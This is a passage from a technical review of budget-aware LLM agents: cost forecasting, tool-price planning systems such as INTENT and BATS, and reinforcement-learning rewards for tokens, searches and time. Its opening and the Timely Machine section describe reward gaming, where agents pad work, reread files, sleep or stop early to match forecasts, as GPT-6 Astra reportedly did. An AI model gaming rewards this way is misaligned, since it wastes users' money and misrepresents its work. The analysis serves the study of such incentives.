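3. Adjusting the work to fit the forecast is often easier than forecasting well.

An agent that has used less than it forecast can then gain by using up the difference, for example by rereading files needlessly or by sleeping, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did when asked to work for a set time. An agent about to exceed its forecast can gain by stopping early.

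Rewarding an agent only for forecast accuracy can distort its choice of method. Suppose one repair uses either 20,000 or 100,000 tokens with equal probability, and another always uses 150,000. The best 90th-percentile forecast for the first repair is 100,000 tokens, which has an average quantile loss of 4,000. A forecast of 150,000 for the second has no loss. The agent would therefore choose the second repair, even though it uses 2.5 times as many tokens on average.

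*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence, which comes from single replies to mathematics problems. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to state a token budget and then answer within it. On one set of problems, the share of answers whose length was within 50 percent of the stated budget rose from 41 to 96 percent during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers set the budget themselves, the length of the answers followed it. The stated budget therefore at least partly determined the length of the answer, so the high match rate does not show that the model had learned to predict how many tokens a problem would need.

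A target of this kind can still be useful. The average answer shrank from 3,043 to 780 tokens, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. A user who wants a firm price may prefer a model that meets its target to one that forecasts accurately, if the quality of the work holds up.

In the same experiment, a model trained with a fixed, loose tolerance began to inflate its budgets late in training, because the reward for a correct answer was highest when its length was at the lower edge of the range the budget allowed. At a tolerance of 50 percent, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earned 0.75 with an accurate budget of 1,000 and 1.0 with a budget of 2,000. Li and colleagues therefore tightened the tolerance steadily during training.

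A better formula would have fixed that flaw, but no formula removes the underlying incentive in every case. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, the best-scoring forecast sometimes differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that forecast. If the forecast's influence is limited and there are two possible outcomes, such as staying within a limit or exceeding it, a designer can make this gap as small as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes, and a forecast in tokens has thousands of possible outcomes.

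The remedy is to score each forecast against a separate run whose context doesn't contain it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a similar approach for question-answering systems, in which an answer is occasionally hidden from everyone and checked automatically, and the system is rewarded only on those occasions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the system then has no incentive to influence events, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens when someone reads the answer. The replay method already keeps the forecast out of the run, since the run was over before the model made its forecast.

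That separation protects only the training of the forecast. If a deployed agent can see its forecast while it works, and the developer still rewards it for matching that forecast, the agent again has an incentive to pad its work. Rewarding it for spending less would discourage padding but give it more reason to stop early. Hiding the forecast from the working agent would avoid both problems, but the agent could then no longer use it to plan. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements on agents doing real tasks.

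## Choosing actions with cost estimates

A cost forecast can change what an agent does without retraining the model. The software around the agent receives each action before running it, so it can compare the expected cost with the money left, then run the action, block it or show the agent the numbers. Researchers have tested several such methods on existing models since late 2025.

### Agents that know the prices

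The simplest method is to tell the agent what each action costs and trust it to stay within the budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents gather information from online services. Each task had a budget of 50 credits, and each tool had a random price between 5 and 50 credits per call. The agents saw every price and, after each call, their total spending. GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget in 32.8 percent of tasks, and GPT-5 nano in 12.4 percent.

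In one of these tasks, a user wanted Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent noted the 50-credit budget and spent 38 credits on the cash flow. It then wrote that it would use the remaining 12 for the balance sheet, which cost 23, and finished 11 credits over budget. The remaining budget and the balance sheet's price were both in its context, and one line of code could have compared them.

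*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found similar behavior. Most of the open models made fewer calls as the price rose but still exceeded the stated budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to complying, while Gemma often went over budget even when a call cost more than $50. *CostBench* (2025) tests the harder skill of finding the cheapest sequence of tools for a task. GPT-5 found it less than 75 percent of the time on longer tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than a rule that always picks the cheapest next tool. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may comply better. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents often exceed a stated allowance unless overspending had consequences during their training.

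### Pricing the rest of the plan

Liu, Tian and colleagues built a system called INTENT that checks each tool call before it runs:

1. The agent proposes a call and explains what it wants to find out.
2. A small trained model estimates the probability that the result will serve that purpose.
3. Another trained model invents a result in which the call succeeds. The agent continues from there and proposes its next call, and the process repeats until the agent is ready to answer.
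4. The software divides each call's price by its probability of success, to allow for retries, and adds up the results.
5. The software multiplies the total by a safety factor and blocks the proposed call if the product exceeds the money left. It also blocks any call whose own price exceeds the money left.

The invented results do not have to be accurate, since even a made-up balance sheet can show which tool the agent would use next. After a block, the agent sees the planned calls with their prices and probabilities, but not the invented results, so it cannot mistake them for real data.

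Suppose an agent plans two calls and has a budget of 50 credits.

| Call | Price | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Second | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Total | 25 | | 42.5 |

With a safety factor of 1, INTENT allows the first call because the total, 42.5, is less than 50. A factor of 1.2 raises the total to 51, so INTENT blocks the call.

The experiments used a factor of 0.5, which lowers the total to 21.25, less than the combined price of the two calls. At that setting, INTENT allows a plan to start even if its expected cost is twice the budget, so only the check on the call's own price guarantees that the agent never overspends. The agent can also override the forecast by immediately proposing a blocked call again, which INTENT then allows if there is enough money to pay for it.

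In the Google task, INTENT estimated that the 38-credit tool had a 0.35 chance of success, which made its expected cost about 109 credits, and blocked it. INTENT also blocked the agent's next proposal, a 7-credit tool with a 0.02 chance, but allowed the third, a 9-credit tool. The agent then chose the income statement for 11 credits and the balance sheet for 23, bringing the total to 43. The 38-credit tool had worked on the first try in the earlier run, so INTENT's estimate of its chance may have been too low, but blocking it still led to a cheaper plan.

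### When retries are not independent

Dividing a price by the chance of success gives the correct expected cost if earlier attempts don't change that chance. Liu, Tian and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because an agent can learn from a failed attempt. For example, suppose an error message shows the right date format and raises the chance of success on later attempts from 0.5 to 0.95. The expected cost of the first call in the table then falls from 30 credits to about 23.

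The result is not an upper bound if failures tend to persist. Suppose the first tool has a 50 percent chance of success because its database covers half of all companies. If the company is missing, retrying will not help. The two-call plan has a 74 percent chance of finishing within 50 credits if retries are independent, but a 50 percent chance if the tool either always works or never does. INTENT would make the same forecast in both cases, because the chance of success on the first attempt is the same.

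The 74 percent figure also shows the limits of using an average. The expected cost is well under the budget, yet more than a quarter of runs would run out of credits before finishing. For a 90 percent chance of success, the user would have to budget 70 credits.

One remedy is to lower the estimated chance after each failure, as Laplace's rule does for the accounting agent. If the estimate starts at 0.5, one failure would lower it to one-third and raise the expected cost of the first call from 30 credits to 45. INTENT's predictor takes the agent's latest reasoning as input, which may mention earlier failures, but the formula doesn't require the estimate to fall.

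### What INTENT gained

In the next table, a task counts as passed only if the agent solved it within the budget. Token use is relative to an agent that had no price information.

| Method | Passed: GPT-4.1 mini | Passed: GPT-5 nano | Tokens: GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens: GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 18.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Told prices and spending | 30.9% | 48.5% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
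| Search that drops unaffordable calls | 44.9% | 57.2% | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | 1.70 | 2.40 |

The third method tries alternatives in turn and abandons a path when the agent can't pay for its next call. It stays within budget without forecasting costs, so it is a better baseline than the agents that were free to overspend. INTENT beat it by about 19 points with both models.

Most of that gain does not seem to require an elaborate forecast. When the researchers checked only the next call instead of simulating later ones, GPT-4.1 mini still passed 60.2 percent of tasks. When they replaced the trained predictor with each tool's average success rate in past records, it passed 62.7 percent. That is one point from the full system's result, a difference that could easily be chance with 765 tasks. A table of past success rates, much like a database's stored statistics, may therefore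 be nearly enough.

The random prices probably made the problem easier. They were unrelated to quality, so an agent lost no quality on average by switching to a cheaper tool. If expensive tools work better, as they often do in practice, switching would save less.

### The cost of planning

INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agents that simply knew the prices, and users would have waited more than three times as long. The 50-credit budget covered only tool fees, so an agent can stay within budget on every task while the total bill rises.

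With GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT lowered average tool fees to 24.9 credits, from 43.4 for the agent that knew the prices. It also added 1.14 times as many tokens as the agent without price information used. If all tokens cost the same, INTENT lowers the total bill only when the tokens used by the agent without price information cost less than about 16 credits per task. For GPT-5 nano, the threshold is about 5 credits. INTENT is therefore best suited to expensive tools and cheap models. Above these thresholds, a user pays more in total but gets more tasks solved, which may still be worthwhile.

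*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) closes this loophole by charging planning and work to the same allowance:

b_next = b − c − w,

where b is the number of model calls left, c the number used to decide what to do, and w the number used to do it. If each step takes one call of each kind, an allowance of 20 calls pays for only ten steps of work. Even this measure is incomplete, because two calls can differ greatly in length. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) counts tokens, waiting time and the harm done by changing plans too often. It recommends making a new plan only when the expected benefit exceeds the sum of these costs.

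### Showing the agent what is left

A budget tracker is a meter that the agent can see, and it leaves the forecasting to the agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built one for agents that search the web. After every tool result, the software adds the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The agent's instructions also set a pace:

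| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5, on varied topics | up to 3 |
| 30–70% | 2–3, more precise | 1–2 |
| 10–30% | 1 | at most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential and instead of a search |

The researchers also built a larger system called BATS, which combines the tracker with planning and checking. The agent starts with clues, such as a profession, that can suggest candidates, and saves narrow details for testing them. It keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, the model compares each clue with the evidence and considers the remaining budget. It then accepts the answer, continues on the same path or starts another. After accepting an answer, it uses any leftover budget for new attempts, and a judge model picks the final answer.

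The next table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Agent | Limit on each tool | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | $0.10 | $0.79 |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | $0.07 | $0.53 |
| BATS | 100 | 24.6% | $1.10 | about $4.50 |

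With both agents limited to 10 searches per question, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points and cost by 31 percent compared with the plain agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasize that the tracker with a limit of 10 matched the plain agent with a limit of 100 at 31 percent lower cost. The higher limit hardly mattered, however, because the plain agent made only about 14 searches per question.

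BATS nearly doubled the plain agent's accuracy at 11 times the cost. It limited only tool calls, which came to about 10 cents per question at the study's rate of a tenth of a cent each. Tokens had no limit and cost another dollar per question. BATS compares better with running the plain agent repeatedly and taking a majority vote. On a Chinese set of similar questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer got more than 37 percent right for about 23 cents per question, while voting needed more than 50 cents to do as well.

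The tracker helped most when the limit was likely to interrupt the work. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 commands, it raised the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash solved from 36.8 to 55.4 percent, while the token cost stayed at about 19 cents per task. The plain agent used 46 commands on average, so many of its runs probably ended before it had finished a repair. An agent that knows it is near the limit has a chance to submit the work it has done so far.

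Seeing the remaining budget helps an agent only if it can judge how long the budget will last, and Liu, Wang and colleagues say that models often underestimate how much they consume. In tests by Liu, Tian and colleagues where tools had different prices, BATS passed 53.0 percent of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 52.8 percent with GPT-5 nano. It used 4.1 and 5.8 times as many tokens, respectively, as the agents without price information. The tests may understate what BATS can do, because the researchers had to adapt it from separate limits for each tool to a single shared budget.

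### Searching a tree of partial runs

BATS usually reconsiders its path only when the agent proposes an answer. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method that can abandon a path after any step. The software stores partial runs as branches of a tree and can resume any of them. After each step, the agent's model also scores how much the step helped, from −4 to +4. The software adds this score to the path's previous score, which is on a scale of 1 to 10, and divides the sum by ten to get the path's value V. Scoring the change made by each step is meant to counter models' tendency to overrate their overall progress.

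The probability of continuing a given path is proportional to

V^(1/r),

where r is the share of the budget left, for searches or output tokens, whichever is smaller. Suppose there are two paths with values of 0.6 and 0.3.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better path |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The agent therefore explores weaker paths while it has plenty of budget and concentrates on the best one as the budget runs out. If a path's value reaches 0.8, the agent answers. If the value has risen but is still below 0.8, the agent takes another step in the same direction. Otherwise it tries a different approach.

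Li, Deng and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions that require facts from several documents. With five searches, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8 percent of the questions exactly right using the method, compared with 33.4 percent using a majority vote over repeated runs with 20 searches. Qwen3-30B scored 38.6 percent using the method with five searches and 29.3 percent using voting with 20. Part of the advantage may come from the method's rule of forcing an answer from the best path when the budget is nearly gone. Voting counts only finished runs, and a tight token limit may have left few of them.

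Branching alone made the results worse. Given ten searches, GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.8 percent with voting and 21.5 percent with a tree that chose paths at random. Adding the critic raised the tree's score to 30.9 percent, and making the choice of path depend on the remaining budget raised it to 38.8 percent.

The researchers also prove that, given enough budget, the method will reach a confident answer with high probability. This guarantee has little practical use. Suppose there are ten candidate paths, the exponent never exceeds 5, and every step on the right path adds 0.1 to its value. With values between 0.1 and 1, the proof guarantees a 95 percent chance of a confident answer only with a budget of roughly 20 million steps. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

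The critic's output counts toward the token limit, so the limit covers some of the method's planning. But it excludes input tokens, including those the critic uses to reread the history at every step. The tests also used a single search tool with a uniform price. Going back to an earlier branch is harmless after a web search but may be impossible after an agent has deleted a file or paid for a machine.

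### Weighing another look against its price

A call that fits within the budget may still not be worth making. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent explicit probabilities so that it can compare the value of more information with its price.

They first used a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first, which multiplies the prize by a discount d. Let q be the probability that the prize is in the likeliest box, and V the value of continuing if that box turns out to be empty. Guessing is worth q, and checking is worth

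d × (q + (1 − q)V).

Suppose three boxes have probabilities 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04 of being the right one. Guessing the first box immediately is worth 0.68. If the agent checks that box and finds it empty, the second box's probability rises to 0.28 ÷ 0.32 = 0.875. With a discount d of 0.2, checking is worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.19, so the agent should guess. With a discount of 0.9, checking is worth 0.86, so it should check. The two options are equally good at a discount of about 0.71. The paper's shortcut is to guess whenever q, the probability of the most likely box, is greater than d, but at a discount of 0.70 the agent would then check when guessing is slightly better.

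Qwen3-8B played optimally in 94 of 100 puzzles when it had the probabilities and in 23 when it did not. The difference is at least partly due to missing information, because no player can reliably find the best move without the probabilities. The model also needed to reason, since it played optimally in only 20 puzzles when it had the probabilities but its thinking mode was turned off.

The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a document first. It should retrieve if

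d × (chance of being right with the document) ≥ chance of being right without it.

The model's stated confidence initially had an average calibration error of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues used the model's record on earlier questions to correct the stated figures, which reduced the error to 3 points. Giving the model the corrected probabilities raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In a second task, the model had to read a data file in an unknown format and could run tests before trying its code. Estimates of the format based on the file's name raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240.

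Wrong probabilities can do more harm than missing ones. In a version of the file task where the researchers also trained the agent, the reward was 0.269 with the normal estimates, 0.251 when the estimates treated every format as equally likely, and 0.203 when they gave 95 percent confidence to wrong formats.

The same reasoning applies to costs in dollars. If a right answer is worth v and a search raises the chance of getting it from p to p′, the search is worth at most v(p′ − p). For an answer worth $2, raising the chance from 0.4 to 0.7 justifies spending up to 60 cents.

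### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| INTENT | a fixed price per call and records of past calls | persistent failures; planning costs outside the budget |
| Budget tracker and BATS | a limit on each tool | agents that misjudge how far the budget will go |
| Tree search | a limit, a reliable critic and the ability to go back | irreversible actions; tools with different prices |
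| Calibrate-Then-Act | probabilities of success and the value of succeeding | confidently wrong probabilities |

The tracker is the easiest to add because it needs no training data or second model. INTENT is better suited to tools with widely varying prices, and it can adapt when prices change because they are an input to its formula. It achieved strong results with records of only a few thousand past calls. Calibrate-Then-Act is the only one of the four that can make an agent skip a call it can afford because the result isn't worth the price. This requires a value for success, which the agent may have to ask its user for.

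None of these tests included a charge that continues after the call ends. To use INTENT on the DN42 agent's rented machines, a developer would have to replace the fixed price per call with the hourly rate multiplied by the planned hours. The software would also have to count each repeated deployment as a new purchase.

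## Reinforcement learning under a budget

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to take actions that earn higher rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it learns, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The planning methods in the previous section left the model unchanged and used software to track its spending. A developer can instead train the model to work within a budget by basing its reward on both task success and the amount spent. Unlike the training on forecasts described earlier, this does not require the model to forecast costs.

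### A price on spending

The standard mathematical model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a series of decisions in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version also gives each action a cost and limits the average total:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B.

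R and C are the total reward and cost of a run, E means the average over many runs, and B is the budget.

Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, analyzes a common way to solve such problems, the Lagrangian method. It replaces the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost and charges the agent for average spending above the budget:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − B) = E[R − λC] + λB.

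While λ is fixed, λB is a constant, so the agent only has to maximize R − λC, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. If the price is too low, the agent overspends. If it is too high, the agent leaves money unspent that could have bought more successes. After each round of training, the software therefore adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(E[C] − B)),

where η controls the size of the adjustment.

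Suppose an agent has three ways to do a task. A quick attempt costs 2 credits and succeeds 50 percent of the time, a medium one costs 6 and succeeds 66 percent, and a thorough one costs 10 and succeeds 90 percent. The budget is 6 credits, a success is worth 1, and η is 0.01. The middle columns show each attempt's value minus the price of the credits it uses.

| Round | λ | Quick | Medium | Thorough | Agent's choice | Cost minus budget | New λ |
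|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.90 | thorough | +4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | thorough | +4 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 | quick | −4 | 0.04 |

From here the price alternates between 0.04 and 0.08, and the agent alternates between thorough and quick attempts. It spends an average of exactly 6 credits and succeeds 70 percent of the time. It never chooses the medium attempt, even though that is the best one that always stays within 6 credits, because the mixture succeeds more often for the same average cost.

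### When the average is the wrong limit

Half of the runs in that example used 10 credits, which is over the budget of 6. A more extreme policy could spend nothing on nine runs out of ten and 10B on the other and still satisfy the constraint, because its average is B.

*Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) measured the effect in a simulation of online advertising. The advertiser had an average of 10 units to spend on each of 1,000 customers, and in one simulation it spent an average of 10.012. But 32.7 percent of customers cost more than 10, and 28.7 percent cost at least 15. Boutilier and Lu consider a limit on average spending suitable when a policy runs many times and money saved on one run can pay for another. A company with thousands of similar tasks a day meets those conditions, but the user of the DN42 agent had only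 one run and one credit card.

Even with 1,000 customers, variations in spending did not always average out, and the total exceeded the budget in 13 of 30 simulations, once by 11.7 percent. When the software redistributed the remaining money among customers after every step, the total stayed within budget in all 100 trials and the advertiser earned about as much as before. But in a second simulation based on a real advertiser's data, redistribution lowered earnings by 12 percent under the tightest budget.

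In the first simulation, the advertiser earned half to two-thirds less when it held each customer to a fixed sum. That probably overstates the loss from strict limits, because the policy reused actions planned for an average limit rather than a strict one.

Other kinds of limit would reject the extreme policy:

| Limit | Condition | Nine runs at zero and one at 10B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ B | passes |
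| Chance of overspending | P(C > B) ≤ 5% | fails, because the chance is 10% |
| Average of the most expensive tenth of runs | at most B | fails, because that average is 10B |
| Every run | C ≤ B | fails |

A limit on the chance of overspending doesn't restrict the amount overspent. If the user tolerated a 10 percent chance, a policy that overspent on one run in ten would meet the limit whether that run cost 10B or 1,000B. A limit on the cost of the most expensive runs does restrict the amount, but such runs are rare, so a developer needs many runs to measure their cost. Software can enforce a limit of B on every run without statistics by stopping each run before it exceeds B.

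### One policy for any budget

Another drawback of a constrained process is that the developer has to choose B before training. If users set their own budgets, the developer would need a separate policy for every amount. Boutilier and Lu therefore introduced the budgeted Markov decision process, in which the budget is an input to the policy.

At each step, this policy chooses an action and decides how much to spend after each possible result. Suppose 6 credits are left and the next action costs 2, leaving 4. If the action has two equally likely results, the policy can plan to spend 8 credits after the promising one and nothing after the other, because the average is still 4. This gets more value from the money, but it also explains why so many customers in the simulation cost more than their share.

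The calculation also gives the expected earnings for each budget, so an advertiser can see where extra spending stops paying off. Doubling the advertiser's total budget from 5,000 to 10,000 raised its expected earnings by only 15 percent.

Boutilier and Lu's algorithm works only if the number of states is finite and the probabilities are known. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues removed both requirements in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) by training a neural network to estimate the future reward and cost of each action at each budget. They tested the method in three simulations.

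The first was a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one. When the agent collecting the training data explored in search of reward, nearly all the data came from the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly on small budgets. This problem went away when the agent explored with budgets drawn from the whole range.

In the second, a dialogue system filled in a form, such as a restaurant booking. It could ask for each answer by speech, which it might mishear, or through a keypad, which might annoy the user into hanging up, and the cost was the user hanging up. In the third, a car earned more reward the faster it drove on a two-lane road, and the cost was the share of time it spent in the oncoming lane to overtake.

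For the dialogue and driving tasks, Carrara and colleagues compared their single network with ten policies, each trained separately with the Lagrangian method, and the network did almost as well. It kept to every budget in the dialogue task. In the driving task, however, the car still spent about 10 percent of its time in the oncoming lane when the budget was zero, so a policy that takes a budget as input can exceed it even on average. They suggest that approximation errors made the network underestimate the cost.

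### Reasoning to a set length

Language models can take a budget as input very easily, because a developer can write it into the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to mathematics problems and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

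A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. A second version treats the target as a maximum. Its reward is zero for a wrong answer, and for a correct one it is

α × (maximum length − actual length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1.

A correct answer exactly at the maximum length scores 0.5, a shorter one scores more, and one slightly over scores less, but more than zero. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this gradual penalty because a sharp cutoff would have given the model less to learn from during training.

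Average lengths came within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics and missed it by 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. These averages cover a whole set of problems, so answers that are too long can offset ones that are too short, and individual answers may miss by more. The exact version was about one point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, and the maximum version matched that model. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both were 20 to 25 points more accurate than a method that enforces length by cutting the reasoning off or forcing it to continue.

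Developers have since used these rewards on other models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and then about 100 with the maximum reward, for limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Fewer searches

In an agent's run, most of the cost may come from tools and the text they return. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained three small models to answer questions with at most B searches. Part of the reward is for a correct answer, and part is for saving searches. For a correct attempt that used u searches, the second part is approximately

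(B − u)/B × (1 − (u − fewest)/(most − fewest)),

where "fewest" and "most" refer to the correct attempts at the same question. A wrong attempt gets zero for this part. If B is 5 and three correct attempts used 1, 2 and 4 searches, they score 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Sun and colleagues then multiply this score by the share of attempts that were correct, so the model learns to save searches mainly on questions it can already answer.

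In the first phase of training, the software showed the model how many searches it had left at every turn and gradually lowered the budget from five searches to one. In the second phase, the software showed only the total budget at the start, as it would in actual use.

With a budget of five, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1 percent correct across seven question sets, compared with 40.3 percent for the best competing method. On one of these sets, with a budget of six, it gave 0.354 correct answers per search, compared with 0.276 and 0.212 for two competing methods. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that it made about 1.1 searches per question, while the others made about 1.4 and 1.8.

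In a test with Qwen3-4B, removing the reward for avoiding searches lowered accuracy from 37.5 to 34.8 percent and raised the average number of searches from about 1.1 to 1.5.

The evidence that the trained model makes good use of a larger budget is weaker. On one set of 125 questions, its accuracy rose from about 40 percent with five searches to about 42 percent with eight, which is more searches than it ever had in training. That gain amounts to only two or three more correct answers.

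### Budgets in seconds

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained Qwen3-8B to finish within a time limit T. The model could call a timer that reported the elapsed time. An attempt that finished at time t earned:

- nothing if it was late;
- a small fixed reward if it was on time but wrong;
- the fixed reward, the reward for a correct answer, and a bonus proportional to sin(π/2 × t/T) if it was on time and correct.

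The bonus increases with the time used, reaching 71 percent of its maximum at half the limit and 99 percent at nine-tenths. Ma and colleagues wanted the model to make full use of its time, but the formula also rewards pointless rechecking or waiting, which GPT-6 Astra did in some of its timed runs. The trained model did not always take advantage of this. In one published example, it had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem, checked the timer twice, and answered soon after the second reading, which was 1.36 seconds.

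The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time when the limit was three-quarters of the usual time.

| Training | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning on timed examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| … then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| … then reinforcement learning with the time reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

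Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. The time reward raised the score by two of the 30 problems on AIME and by four points on GPQA, but did not raise it on MATH. Ordinary reinforcement learning undid much of what the model had learned about time, which the time reward avoided.

### Agents that take any budget

The most thorough comparison of rewards is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026). Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests in simulated apps by writing Python code. Each model had a budget in tokens, app calls, or steps (agent turns), and the software showed it the total and remaining budget at every turn.

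The table lists six of the rewards. R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is spending divided by the budget, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The last column shows how many percentage points each reward's rate of success within budget was below the best one's, averaged over all budgets and experiments.

| Name | Within budget | Over budget | Success at 50% over budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
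| Gate | R | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | R | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Cost | R − c/2 | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R | R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| Rate | R | R − Λ | 0 to 1 | 7.5 |
| Dual | R | R − Λ − ½ min(1, c − 1) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.9 |

The penalty Λ comes from the Lagrangian method, but it applies once to any run that exceeds its budget, no matter by how much. Training adjusts Λ according to the share of runs that overspend. Each budget has its own Λ, because with a shared one the agent could overspend on tight budgets and compensate on generous ones. The results show the theoretical weakness of limiting only the chance of overspending. Rate, which limits only that chance, had the largest shortfall in the table, and Dual, which also penalizes the amount overspent, had the smallest.

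Dual, Gate, Linear-Cost and Sigmoid-Gate were within one point of each other, and most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, so their order could easily change. Gate is the simplest of the four and a reasonable place to start. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks, possibly because it made them too cautious near the limit.

Stopping training runs at the budget did 7.6 points worse than Gate. Neither method gives credit for a success that comes too late, but Gate lets the agent continue past the limit, so training can discourage what it did there. If training always cuts the agent off at the limit, the agent doesn't need to learn to stop by itself.

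Even when told it had a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37 percent of tasks within it, and the smaller model solved 19 percent. Training on success alone helped somewhat, but those agents used roughly the same amount whatever their budget was. Training with the better budget rewards improved on both the untrained agents and those trained on success alone, including with budgets that were not in the training data. The improvement under step budgets also carried over to harder tasks and to a separate benchmark of personal-assistant work.

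No reward made the agents comply every time, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Each agent also managed only one resource. An agent trained to take fewer steps might write more tokens in each one, and its reward would not discourage that.

### Spending less or knowing the cost

An agent could earn most of these rewards by spending less in general, without being able to predict a task's cost. No published study appears to have asked an agent trained under a budget to forecast its spending, so the evidence is indirect.

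Some of the evidence suggests that trained agents learn to adapt to their budget, not only to use less. Lamb and colleagues found that token and step use generally rose with both the stated budget and the difficulty of the task. Three of their trained agents had also learned to combine app calls when steps were scarce, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The model that Ma and colleagues trained reasoned for longer when it had more time, while untrained Qwen models hardly changed.

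Other results look more like a general habit of using fewer resources. The search agent that averaged 1.1 searches per question had a budget of six, so the limit can rarely have mattered. When Lamb and colleagues set budgets in app calls, the number of calls varied greatly with task difficulty but little with the budget.

An agent that adapts well to its budget may still be unable to forecast its costs. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra met requested times far better than it predicted durations. Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between skill at a task and skill at forecasting its cost, so there is no reason to expect an agent that uses its budget better to forecast better too.

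If an agent stays near whatever budget the user sets, the user does not need a forecast of how much the agent will use. The user still has to find out whether that budget is enough, and none of the rewards above gives the agent credit for saying at the start that it isn't.

### When prices change

Liu, Tian and colleagues, who built the INTENT planning system, argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong method for agents that pay for tools, because new tools appear and prices change after training. A trained agent has only a tool's description and past calls to go by, so it cannot detect that the service has since become less reliable. Keeping the agent up to date would require frequent retraining, which is expensive for a large model, and the developer would also have to pay for the tool calls made during training.

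A developer can put the current prices in the agent's prompt, as Liu, Tian and colleagues did in their tests. The developer could also vary the prices at random during training, so that the agent learns to respond to the stated prices instead of memorizing typical ones. Ma and colleagues did something similar with time by scaling the generation times they reported to the model to simulate faster and slower machines.

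An agent trained this way could plausibly cope with new prices, but Lamb and colleagues left monetary budgets, and costs that change during a run, to future work. The prices would also have to be explicit, because in *To Call or Not to Call* no model regulated its calls properly when the prompt only implied a cost.

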